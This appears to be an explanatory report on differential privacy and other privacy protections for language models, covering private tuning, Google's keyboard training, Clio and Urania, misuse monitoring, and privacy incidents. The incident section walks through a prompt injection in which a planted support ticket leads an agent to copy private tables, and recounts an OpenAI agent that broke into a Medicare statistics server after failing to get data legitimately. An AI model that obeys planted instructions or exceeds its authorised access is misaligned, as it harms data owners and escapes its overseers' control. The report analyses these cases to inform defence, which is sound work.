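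The artificial data had a clearer advantage in privacy. At ε = 4, membership inference attacks scored 62% to 70% against models tuned on real records with DP-SGD, and about 51% against models tuned on artificial records. Both designs had the same formal guarantee, which is compatible with either result.

### An improved optimiser with puzzling results

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, train on the real records but change the training algorithm. Their DP-AdamW adds privacy noise to AdamW, which is common in language model training and adapts the step size for each parameter. They used a separate reward model to score the tuned models' answers to 300 prompts.

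An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO scored 1.49 at ε = 1, 1.70 at ε = 2 and 1.88 at ε = 3, compared with 1.87 without differential privacy. With DP-SGD, the score was 1.69 at ε = 3. GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed similar patterns. Chen and colleagues recommend an ε between 2 and 5.

These scores are weak evidence. The Llama model scored 1.60 at ε = 0, where it can learn nothing from the data, so training at ε = 1 apparently made it worse. Some scores in the paper's text also differ from those in its tables.

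A bigger problem is that the noise seems too large for a model to learn as well as it does without noise. As written, the algorithm clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each record's gradient. By the paper's formula, the noise on every trained parameter at ε = 3 would then be about seven times the maximum length of the entire gradient. The software may have done something different from the written algorithm, in which case the stated ε may also be wrong.

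### Whether privately tuned models still refuse harmful requests

No study of private preference training appears to have measured how often the resulting model refuses harmful requests. The Anthropic-HH comparisons come closest, but they combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, so a model could score higher by becoming more helpful even if it refused fewer harmful requests.

In *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured refusal under a privacy guarantee, but they steered a model instead of training it. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity as it writes. To calculate these numbers, they measured how that activity differed between desirable and undesirable example answers, clipped each difference, averaged them and added noise.

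Llama 2 7B scored 7.86 on a ten-point scale for refusal without steering, 7.98 with ordinary steering and 7.88 with private steering at a total ε of 4.7. The scale measured general reluctance to answer questions, whether or not they were harmful. Ordinary steering had almost no effect, so these scores provide little evidence about whether privacy weakens refusals.

The noise in private training might prevent a model from learning to refuse new kinds of request. It might also preserve refusals the model already had, because private tuning often changes a model less than ordinary tuning does. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* offers some indirect support for the second possibility, since it found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the knowledge a model had gained from its original training.

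In the same experiments, privately tuned models made more factual errors than ordinary ones but were often better at predicting text. A good average score can hide a change in one important behaviour, so developers should measure refusals directly.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in 84 of 138 models tuned on harmless data, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. A useful test of private preference training would therefore count refusals in the original model, a copy tuned without differential privacy and a copy tuned with it.

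### Training a model to be discreet

A developer can let a model see sensitive information and train it not to reveal that information to the wrong person, instead of limiting what the model learns. Suppose a company's assistant can look up staff records, and only the employee, their supervisor and the human resources department may see a salary. The assistant should tell the supervisor the figure and refuse to tell a curious colleague. This behavior fits contextual integrity, the view that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting.

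In *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 30,897 examples of correct behaviour in this setting. They then asked 10,500 questions about an invented company. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model responded correctly.

| Type of request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 55.3% | 77.0% |
| Permitted requests | 96.0% | 97.3% |
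| Supervisors asking about their staff | 92.4% | 88.7% |
| Forbidden requests | 14.5% | 56.7% |
| Requests containing lies | 0.9% | 33.9% |

The improvement is large, but the model still mishandled about two-thirds of the deceptive requests. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a test of difficult reasoning, fell by 9.3 percentage points.

Fazlija and colleagues link discretion to differential privacy through a game in which an attacker knows some facts about an employee, such as a job title, and questions the assistant to learn the salary. The attacker's advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right. If job titles predict salaries well, the attacker has an advantage whatever the assistant does. The paper also states that if the model's training was (ε, δ)-differentially private, the advantage is at most

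(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the formula limits the advantage to 0.46. But the proof compares models trained on datasets that differ by one record, and the salary in the game is in a document the assistant retrieves when someone asks. A model trained only on public text has an ε of 0 for the company's staff, so the formula gives an advantage of 0, yet that model could copy the salary from the document. The bound is therefore relevant to salaries in the training data but not to those the assistant looks up. It also does not apply to the tuned Qwen models, because Fazlija and colleagues did not train them with differential privacy.

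A model trained to be discreet can share information with some people and withhold it from others, which differentially private training cannot do. However, developers can only estimate how reliable this discretion is from tests, and a clever lie or further fine-tuning may defeat it. The guarantee from differentially private training holds no matter who asks or how, even if someone steals the model and removes its refusals. Because the two methods protect against different leaks, a company that trains an assistant on old staff files and also lets it look up current ones may need both.

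For the current files, ordinary access control is safer than relying on the model's discretion. If software checks the user's permissions before it retrieves a document, the model never receives a salary it should not reveal.

Developers can also put a mathematical limit on what a model reveals from its prompt. *DP-Fusion* (2025) describes a method that runs the model on two versions of a prompt, with and without the risky text, and mixes the two sets of probabilities for the next token. It gives the version with the risky text the most weight that keeps the mixture within a fixed distance of the safe version. Suppose the model would state the right salary with probability 95% if the prompt included the figure and 1% if it did not. Giving the first version a weight of 1% would make the probability about 1.9%. The limit applies to everyone who receives the mixed answer, so the company would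 still need software to decide when a supervisor should get the unmixed one.

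## Deployed systems: how developers protect user data and still watch for misuse

Google uses differential privacy to train the language models in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. The models correct typing and suggest the next word. They learn from what people type, which can include passwords and medical worries. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), Google first tried training on users' phones in 2017 and added formal privacy guarantees in 2022. Developers of large chatbots mostly protect their users in other ways, some of which make dangerous users harder to notice.

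### How Google's keyboard learns from private typing

In Google's older system, each phone computed an update to the model from its own text and sent the update to a server. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the replacement. It relies on confidential computing, which means processing data inside isolated hardware that the operator cannot read:

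1. A key service, itself running in isolated hardware, offers the phone an encryption key. The phone checks a public log that lists the service's software and every program that may later read the data.
2. The phone encrypts its training text and uploads it.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to isolated hardware running one of the listed programs.
4. That program trains the model with added noise and releases only the protected result.

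Outsiders can read the program and check how it adds the noise. Under the old system, they could inspect the software on their phones with some effort, but they could not verify what Google's servers did.

The privacy unit is the device, so the guarantee covers everything one phone contributes. Training takes thousands of rounds, each using text from 6,500 phones, and a user loses some privacy each time their phone takes part. The old system had to use whichever phones were charging and connected to Wi-Fi. The new system has all the uploads before training starts, so it can spread participation evenly across phones, as the figures for an English model after 5,000 rounds show.

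| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds in which one phone took part | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two turns by the same phone | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for the same guarantee | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Google's algorithm, a relative of DP-SGD, adds noise that partly cancels out over later rounds. This works best when each phone's turns in training are far apart.

Daly and colleagues do not give an ε. They state the guarantee as a number ρ, from a variant known as zero-concentrated differential privacy, which limits the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Roughly, the loss can be no worse than a bell curve with mean ρ and standard deviation √(2ρ). A standard formula converts this to ε:

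ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

The new English model has a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model it was tested against. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a sensible choice for millions of phones, these correspond to ε values of about 4.7 and 8.3. Daly and colleagues describe the new privacy budget as three times smaller, which is correct for ρ, but ε falls by less than half.

An ε of 4.7 is reasonable but not strong by the usual thresholds. However, the guarantee covers all of a phone's data, so it protects an account number even if the owner types it a hundred times. VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers only one sequence of text. Both guarantees give little protection to a number that appears on a hundred different people's phones.

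Google tested the new and old models on separate groups of 3.5 million phones each. People typed at about the same speed with both and corrected suggestions about as often. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months. For a Japanese model, the new system used text from 17.8 million phones, while the old system had used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available.

The design also keeps crashes from weakening the privacy guarantee. If training crashed and the program repeated a round with fresh noise, Google's staff could compare the two noisy results and learn more than the proven limit. The key service therefore stores a record of the last release, and the isolated hardware that runs the program will not restart it from any earlier point.

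One drawback is that the text itself now leaves the phone, though encrypted. Its safety depends on the isolated hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known weaknesses. The system has also trained only models with up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

### Whether leading chatbots use it

Most other deployments of differential privacy produce statistics. The US Census Bureau has used it for a map of commuting patterns since 2008, and Apple has used it since 2017 to learn which emoji people choose. Israel's health ministry released a protected dataset of births in 2024. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) explains that Google also uses isolated hardware to analyse data from phones.

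No leading general-purpose model appears to have a published differential privacy guarantee. A developer may have used differentially private training for part of such a model, but an unpublished guarantee is of little use to anyone else, since nobody can work out ε by examining the model. A likely reason for the lack of published guarantees is that private training makes models less capable. VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, and a company competing to sell the most capable model could not accept that.

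Companies offer some customers a simpler protection by leaving their conversations out of the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not train on business customers' data without permission. If a company keeps that promise, its models reveal nothing about those conversations through training, which is equivalent to an ε of 0. However, customers have to trust the company to keep the promise, and it does not cover everyone. Consumer ChatGPT conversations are used for training unless the user opts out, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

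### Filtering personal details

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that masks personal details in text (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). Anyone can download it and run it on their own computer, so the unfiltered text can stay there. OpenAI uses a tuned version in its own work.

The filter processes up to 128,000 tokens at once and labels those that belong to one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, so that each mask starts and ends in a sensible place. Because the filter uses context, it can treat a public figure's name differently from a private person's.

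On a standard benchmark, after OpenAI corrected errors in the labels, the filter found 98.1% of the personal details, and 96.8% of what it masked was personal. If it did as well on a corpus with a million personal details, it would miss about 19,000. It may do much worse on unfamiliar text. In one specialised field, its combined score on these two measures was 54% until OpenAI trained it on a small amount of relevant data, which raised the score to 96%.

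The filter can also remove too much. In OpenAI's own demonstration, it masks a product's launch date and a project's file number in a work email, though neither describes a person. A company that filtered its training data this way would lose some useful facts along with the private ones.

Filtering can remove repeated private information that differential privacy does not protect. If a phone number appears in twelve advertisements, VaultGemma's guarantee no longer limits what the model reveals, but a filter that recognises phone numbers can remove all twelve copies. But a filter may leave in a sentence about "the only dentist in the village", who is easy to identify without a name. Differential privacy protects that sentence if it appears only once, because the guarantee does not depend on recognising what is private. OpenAI warns that its filter is not an anonymisation tool.

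### Confidential computing

OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to stop the company's staff from reading what customers type into a chatbot, which neither filtering nor private training does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of customers had begun testing it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on OpenAI's product page, describes it as an alpha version without a published price.

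Faisal explains that the model processes both prompts and answers inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. In such systems, the processor signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The customer's computer compares this with the fingerprint of the approved software and sends the data only if the two match. OpenAI's engineers should then be unable to read a prompt even while the model is answering it.

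Apple, Google and Meta already run similar systems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse, so the protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption between two people.

Confidential computing does not affect what a model has memorised. If a model learned someone's phone number in training, it can still output it, however secure the hardware it runs on. The table compares the protections.

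| Measure | What it protects | From whom | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Each record in the training data | Anyone who uses or copies the model | Facts repeated in many records; prompts |
| Privacy Filter | Personal details it recognises | Anyone who sees the filtered text or a model trained on it | Unrecognised details, and people identifiable without them |
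| Private Inference | Prompts and answers during processing | OpenAI's staff and intruders on its servers | Flaws in the hardware; memorised training data |
| Not training on customers' data | Customers' conversations | Users of later models | Staff who can read stored conversations |

Google's keyboard system combines the first and third kinds of protection. The isolated hardware hides the text from Google, and the noise limits what the finished model reveals about that text.

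### Clio: studying conversations without reading them

A company that cannot read conversations may not notice that someone is using its model to plan a cyberattack. It also learns little about ordinary use. Anthropic built Clio to study conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. A language model summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
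2. Software converts the summaries into numbers and groups similar ones together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and a short description of each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Clio then arranges the groups into broader categories that analysts can explore. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it assigned 94% to the right category. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

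Tamkin and colleagues say they did not use differential privacy because it is hard to apply to rich written descriptions. They instead use several imperfect layers of privacy protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows that an attacker can defeat all of Clio's privacy layers together. The attacker adds conversations that Clio will group with the victim's, which causes private information to appear in the published description. In the experiments, the victims were artificial patients, and the attacker knew each one's age, sex and one symptom. The attack recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the histories it reported were almost always correct.

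Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, and the attack worked on fewer victims when Clio processed more conversations. One of the three researchers works at Google, which competes with Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic gave some outside researchers access to Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that independent testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this testing did not consider whether the outside researchers, or people they know, might plant conversations. The two sides disagree partly about how many conversations an attacker could realistically plant, a number that would not matter under a formal guarantee.

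### Urania and the difference a guarantee makes

Google researchers published Urania in 2025 as a differentially private alternative to Clio. It also groups conversations and describes each group, but every step that uses the conversations adds noise or otherwise limits what one of them can change:

1. Software converts each conversation into numbers, and a differentially private algorithm finds the centres of the main groups.
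2. Each conversation joins the nearest group and contributes a limited number of keywords.
3. Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common words.
4. A language model writes a description of the group from those keywords alone.

The language model has no access to the conversations, so the post-processing rule extends the guarantee to whatever it writes. But this approach loses detail. Given only "visa", "deadline" and "employer", the model has to guess how the words fit together, whereas Clio's model has access to summaries of the conversations.

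An example shows how this differs from a simple threshold. Suppose a system publishes a topic if at least 50 conversations mention it, and an attacker has planted 49 conversations about a rare disease. If the topic appears, the attacker knows for certain that somebody else mentioned the disease. If the attacker also knows that only one other user could have mentioned it, the attacker learns that this user did.

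The system could instead add noise to the count, with ε = 1, before comparing it with 50. The topic would then appear with 50% probability if the victim mentioned the disease and 18% if not. An attacker who began with even odds and saw the topic could be only 73% sure that the victim had mentioned it. The 49 planted conversations do not weaken this limit, because the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other record.

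Google has a related system in production, which Daly and colleagues mention as an earlier deployment. A language model summarises users' data inside isolated hardware, and a differentially private program combines the results. The system is limited to narrower questions than Clio, but its privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a language model detecting every private detail.

### Why a private summary cannot flag one user

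The noise that protects a patient's privacy also makes a lone criminal harder to detect. In the example above, if only one person mentions a topic, the noisy count has almost no chance of reaching 50. A network of 500 accounts writing spam would still stand out, because noise meant to hide one conversation is far too small to hide 500.

This limit applies to any differentially private system. Suppose a system raises an alarm when somebody seems to be planning an attack, and treats each user's whole history as one record. If it would raise the alarm with probability f without a certain user's data, including that data can increase the probability to at most e^ε × f + δ. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a negligible δ and ε = 1, the system can detect a lone attacker at most 0.27% of the time. Even at ε = 5, it would miss at least 85% of such attackers.

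To catch 90% of them at the same false-alarm rate, ε would have to be at least 6.8. At that setting, someone who was 50% sure of a fact about an innocent user could become 99.9% sure. This weaker guarantee would have to apply to every user, because the attackers are not known in advance.

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, but it has a similar limitation. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

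These runs have found abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, which Anthropic shut down. The software has one mode that protects privacy and another that identifies people, and only the second lets Anthropic ban someone.

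### Who may read the conversations

Developers have to keep conversations for a while to look for patterns of misuse. An attacker might ask about the weaknesses of a company's software one day and about hiding remote access the next. Another might send hundreds of versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A monitor that examines each request separately and then deletes it could miss both attacks.

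Many businesses had bought access to AI models on the condition that the provider would store nothing. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require that conversations with its most capable models be stored for 30 days, including those of customers with such agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the safeguards. By default, no employee can read the conversations. If an automated system flags one, an approved reviewer can open it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records the access. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule but called it essential.

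In August OpenAI previewed another approach, Private Safety Processing, which it now offers alongside Private Inference. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), conversations stay either on the customer's own systems or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across the conversations. If it finds a danger, OpenAI learns the type and severity and can decide whether to act, but its staff do not see the text. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for human review, because the law requires it to report them.

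Anthropic then announced a similar system, which it planned to introduce in stages from autumn 2026. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses will be able to store the conversations in their own cloud accounts and will receive warnings directly from Anthropic's software.

| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Who receives a warning | Whether the developer's staff can read them |
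|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Anthropic | Yes, a few reviewers after a flag |
| Anthropic's new safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer | No, if the customer chooses automated review |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the type and severity | No, apart from flagged images or text the customer shares |

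The two companies disagreed less than it first seemed, since both think monitoring needs a record of past conversations and both now let the customer hold it. Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can improve both privacy and safety. That is plausible when a bank's employee misuses a model or a thief steals the bank's password, because the bank wants to know about the misuse and can investigate it.

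Warning the customer is a less convincing safeguard when the customer is the attacker, because a criminal company will not investigate itself. OpenAI can still suspend the account, but it has to rely on a label it cannot check. Suppose one account in 10,000 is dangerous, and the software flags 99% of dangerous accounts and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 accounts, it would flag about 101, and about 100 of those would be harmless. A reviewer who can read the text could tell the dangerous accounts from the harmless ones, but a company that sees only labels must punish innocent customers or wait for more evidence.

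OpenAI's announcement also doesn't explain how its software reads text that its staff cannot decrypt. The checks could run inside isolated hardware, but customers would then need to know exactly what those checks can send out. A warning with two fields reveals little, but adding a free-text explanation could reveal the whole conversation.

These arrangements are for businesses. Axios reports that OpenAI's arrangement does not cover personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, and Anthropic already stores its consumer users' conversations. Consumers, who are the most likely to confide in a chatbot about their health, therefore depend mainly on company policy and access controls.

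### How to judge a claim of privacy

A company can describe almost any of these systems as "private", so regulators and customers need a way to check the claim. For differential privacy, the most detailed official guide is NIST's Special Publication 800-226, from March 2025. It arranges the questions an evaluator should ask as a pyramid. The privacy parameters, including ε and the privacy unit, are at the top. The middle covers the algorithm, including whether the software implements it correctly and whether the results are accurate and fair. Security, access control and data collection are at the base. Each level depends on those below it, so a small ε gives little protection if an intruder can copy the original records.

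Google's keyboard system does fairly well by this standard. Google has published ρ and protects whole devices, outsiders can inspect the training program, and the isolated hardware restricts access to the text. The known weaknesses of that hardware are at the base of the pyramid, where a failure would matter most. VaultGemma has a smaller ε, but an evaluator would question its unit of privacy, because its guarantee covers a sequence of text rather than a person. NIST's guide is voluntary and does not make any value of ε a legal standard.

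The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to an AI model itself if the model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that AI models are not always anonymous and must be assessed case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

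Differential privacy can be part of the evidence, along with the choice of training data, filtering and tests against known attacks, but it isn't conclusive. VaultGemma's guarantee would help for a person who appears in one sequence, but the developer would need good test results for someone who appears in twenty. A developer who protected each person's entire data with a small ε would have a much stronger case.

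The opinion is also relevant to confidential computing. Isolated hardware hides a conversation from the provider, but it does not make a model anonymous if the model can still reproduce personal data for its users.

### The American ban on added noise

On 4 June 2026, the US Commerce Department, which includes NIST, barred two of its other agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, from using differential privacy in their statistics. The order does not cover the training of AI models. The agencies must instead protect people by coarsening the figures, for instance by rounding them or combining small areas. They may withhold figures only as a last resort, and may not add noise.

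The department's stated reason is accuracy. Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* reproduces the order, which commits the department to "accurate and objective information" and declares added noise inconsistent with its policies. The concern has some basis. Desfontaines accepts that the protected 2020 census was less accurate than the 2010 one. Noise also matters most in small places, since an error of 10 people is trivial for a city of 100,000 but large for a village of 50.

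Desfontaines replies that the older figures were not safe. The bureau had protected them mainly by swapping details between records, then found that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. It chose differential privacy because that method kept the figures more useful than the others that stopped this attack.

Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other researchers also signed, argues that coarsening can fail to protect anyone. An example adapted from the post has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The bureau publishes only totals for pairs of businesses:

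| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both businesses in South Bend | 13 |
| Both breweries | 21 |
| North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler, the two publicly owned businesses | 16 |

No row gives the size of any one business, but adding the last two totals and subtracting the first gives 24, which is twice the number of people at North Bend's brewery. The brewery therefore employs 12, and subtraction gives the sizes of the South Bend businesses too. If each total contained a little noise, the same calculation would give only a rough estimate.

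Dwork and the other signatories also say the motive was political. They cite a think tank close to the administration, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to work out individuals' citizenship from the census. The order refers only to accuracy. Dwork has a stake in the method as one of its inventors, but anyone can check the arithmetic about the breweries.

The order does not override the law that makes it a crime to publish census data identifying someone. If the bureaus cannot add noise but must still prevent reconstruction, they will have to publish fewer or coarser tables. The village whose count was off by 10 people might then have no separate published count.

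## Incident reports: which privacy failures differential privacy would have prevented

Training the same model with differential privacy, and changing nothing else, would not have prevented most of the well-known privacy failures of recent years. In those cases, the exposed information either was never in the training data or reached people without passing through the model. We can judge this because investigators can usually say what leaked and how once a failure becomes public.

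### Eight cases

In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that privacy is about more than memorisation. They divide privacy failures involving language models into five types and give examples from news and security reports. Most of the cases below come from their paper. The last is from 2026, when an AI agent broke into a government website.

| Case | Date | Information exposed | Cause | Would private training have prevented it? |
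|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2020 | One person's name, address and phone number | The model had memorised a web page | Probably |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Over a million lines of logs, including chats and secret keys | A database open to anyone on the internet | No |
| ChatGPT and photographs | April 2025 | The places where people took their photographs | Inference from small visual details | No |
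| Weibo's AI search | April 2025 | Personal details of the network's users | A search tool gathered and summarised their posts | No |
| Meta AI | Reported July 2025 | Other users' prompts and the chatbot's answers | A software fault | No |
| Grok | 2025 | Over 370,000 conversations | A share button made them searchable online | No |
| Supabase | 2025 | A whole database, in a demonstration | An AI agent obeyed instructions planted by an attacker | No |
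| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June 2026 | Program files, settings and non-public data, but no known personal information | An OpenAI agent exploited a flaw in the website | No |

These cases illustrate different kinds of failure, so one in eight is not an estimate of how often private training would help.

### Text the model had memorised

The GPT-2 case is the only one in which the model itself stored the personal information. A software developer had posted contact details on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and an attack on the largest version of GPT-2 recovered them. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the case to show that people who publish something for one purpose have not agreed to every other use of it.

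Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who carried out the attack, reported that each personal detail they extracted came from a single training document. A guarantee with the document as its privacy unit is designed for this situation. A guarantee for shorter sequences would be weaker if the document repeated the details, so the verdict is only "probably".

Mireshghallah and Li think researchers overrate the risk of models reciting their training data. They say that reciting pretraining text poses no significant risk, especially if the text appeared fewer than four times. That seems too strong, because the GPT-2 study they cite in support extracted personal details that appeared in only one document. They are more convincing on fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and the model trains on each example more often.

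Private training would also do less to protect some of the most dangerous text, because that text is often repeated. Mireshghallah and Li cite a security company's search of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. The December 2024 edition contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of which appeared on more than one page. A filter that recognises keys would deal with these better than the noise added in private training.

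### Prompts, memory and connected tools

Supabase is a database service that companies can connect to an AI agent. In the 2025 case, the agent had permission to read every table. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker, posing as a customer, sends a support ticket containing instructions for the agent.
2. An employee asks the agent to look through the open tickets.
3. The agent treats the attacker's instructions as part of its task and reads private tables.
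4. It copies what it finds into the ticket, where the attacker can read it.

This technique is called prompt injection. General Analysis, the security company that reported the weakness, demonstrated it on made-up data, so no real customers were affected. Private training would not have helped, because the agent read the database after its training had ended. A model trained without any personal information could have followed the same instructions.

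Mireshghallah and Li cite the programmer Simon Willison, who says such attacks are possible when an agent can read private data, reads text from untrusted people, and can send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the attack. With read-only access to the database, for example, the agent could not have written anything into the ticket.

Information can also leak this way without an attacker. Many chatbots now store what users told them in earlier conversations, and one that speaks its answers may read out a private detail on a crowded train. Differentially private training does not protect this stored information.

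### Inference from public information

In April 2025, people began uploading ordinary photographs to ChatGPT and asking where they were taken. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models often answered correctly, even for a dimly lit bar or a street corner. A stalker could do the same with someone else's picture. Training with differential privacy does not limit inferences that rest on general knowledge, so it would help only if the model recognised a place from a single training image, such as the only photograph online of somebody's front door.

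Robin Staab and colleagues found that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments, with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess. A few such inferences can reveal who wrote an anonymous text (deanonymisation).

Suppose a model infers that a writer lives in a city of 500,000 people, has a job that one person in 1,000 has, is in their early thirties (about one in 15) and keeps an unusual pet (one in 50). If these traits are independent, we would expect fewer than one other resident to match all of them, so anyone who matches is probably the writer.

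AI tools can also gather facts that were already public but hard to find. Weibo, a Chinese social network with 256 million daily users, has an AI search feature that retrieves and summarises people's posts. In April 2025, users discovered that searching for an account name could bring up personal details about its owner. Some suspected that the feature was also using private posts.

In another of Mireshghallah and Li's examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Websites often ask for a pet's name as a security question, so this could help a thief take over an account. Training the model with differential privacy would not have prevented this, because the tool read the name from the web page.

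### Software faults and shared links

Several of the largest exposures were not caused by the model. The security company Wiz found DeepSeek's database open to anyone in January 2025. A month later, a breach at the chatbot service OmniGPT exposed more than 34 million messages from over 30,000 accounts. A fault in Meta AI showed people other users' prompts. Grok's users apparently did not realise that sharing a conversation would make it public.

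Companies could have reduced these risks by restricting access, storing less and explaining what the share button did. Confidential computing might also have limited what an intruder could read. Differentially private training does not protect a stored transcript, but it could limit later damage if other developers collect exposed conversations from the open web as training data. A model trained this way, with each conversation as one record, is unlikely to reproduce a detail found in only one conversation.

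A company can also lose control of conversations without any fault or break-in. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted, because of a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*. Differentially private training would not keep those conversations out of a legal case.

### The agent that entered a Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a website of statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

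The agent found a way to run commands on the website's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or passwords. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information "at this stage". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded.

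Differentially private training would not have kept the agent from finding the flaw, or taught it to stop when it could not get the data legitimately. Preventing this behavior requires monitoring, restricted internet access, and training that makes agents respect limits, which all belong to alignment and security.

Differential privacy could still help the agency that holds the data. If a public-facing server contains only statistics with added noise, and patients' records are on a separate system, an intruder who copies everything on the server learns little about any patient. This protection depends on how the agency prepares its statistics, not on how OpenAI trains its models.

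### Where researchers put their effort

Mireshghallah and Li argue that research on AI privacy concentrates on the wrong failures. They gathered papers published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and security. They used GPT-4.1 to identify 1,322 papers about AI privacy and sort them by the type of failure they address.

| Type of failure | Typical research topics | Share of papers |
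|---|---|---|
| A model recites its training data | Extraction, membership inference, private training, unlearning | 48.4% |
| A provider exposes conversations | Federated learning, encryption, confidential computing | 43.6% |
| A model infers personal traits | Locating photographs, profiling users | 5.8% |
| A model or agent leaks what it has been given to read | Prompt injection, leaks from connected tools | 2.0% |
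| A model gathers scattered public facts | Extracting personal information from public sources | 0.2% |

The bottom row amounts to about three papers. The last three types together make up 4.4% of the papers at machine learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language conferences.

The imbalance is too large for sorting errors to explain, but the smallest figures are unreliable. Mireshghallah and Li checked 50 of the model's classifications and found 96% correct, and the 4% error rate is higher than the share of either of the two smallest categories. The period also starts years before chatbots became popular, when there were hardly any AI agents to study, so counting only papers from 2025 would be a fairer test of current priorities.

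The number of papers on a problem also doesn't show how much research it needs. Differential privacy attracts theorists partly because it has an exact definition, and nobody has defined as precisely what it means for an agent to handle personal information appropriately. The argument that researchers neglect the more harmful failures therefore depends on incidents like those above.

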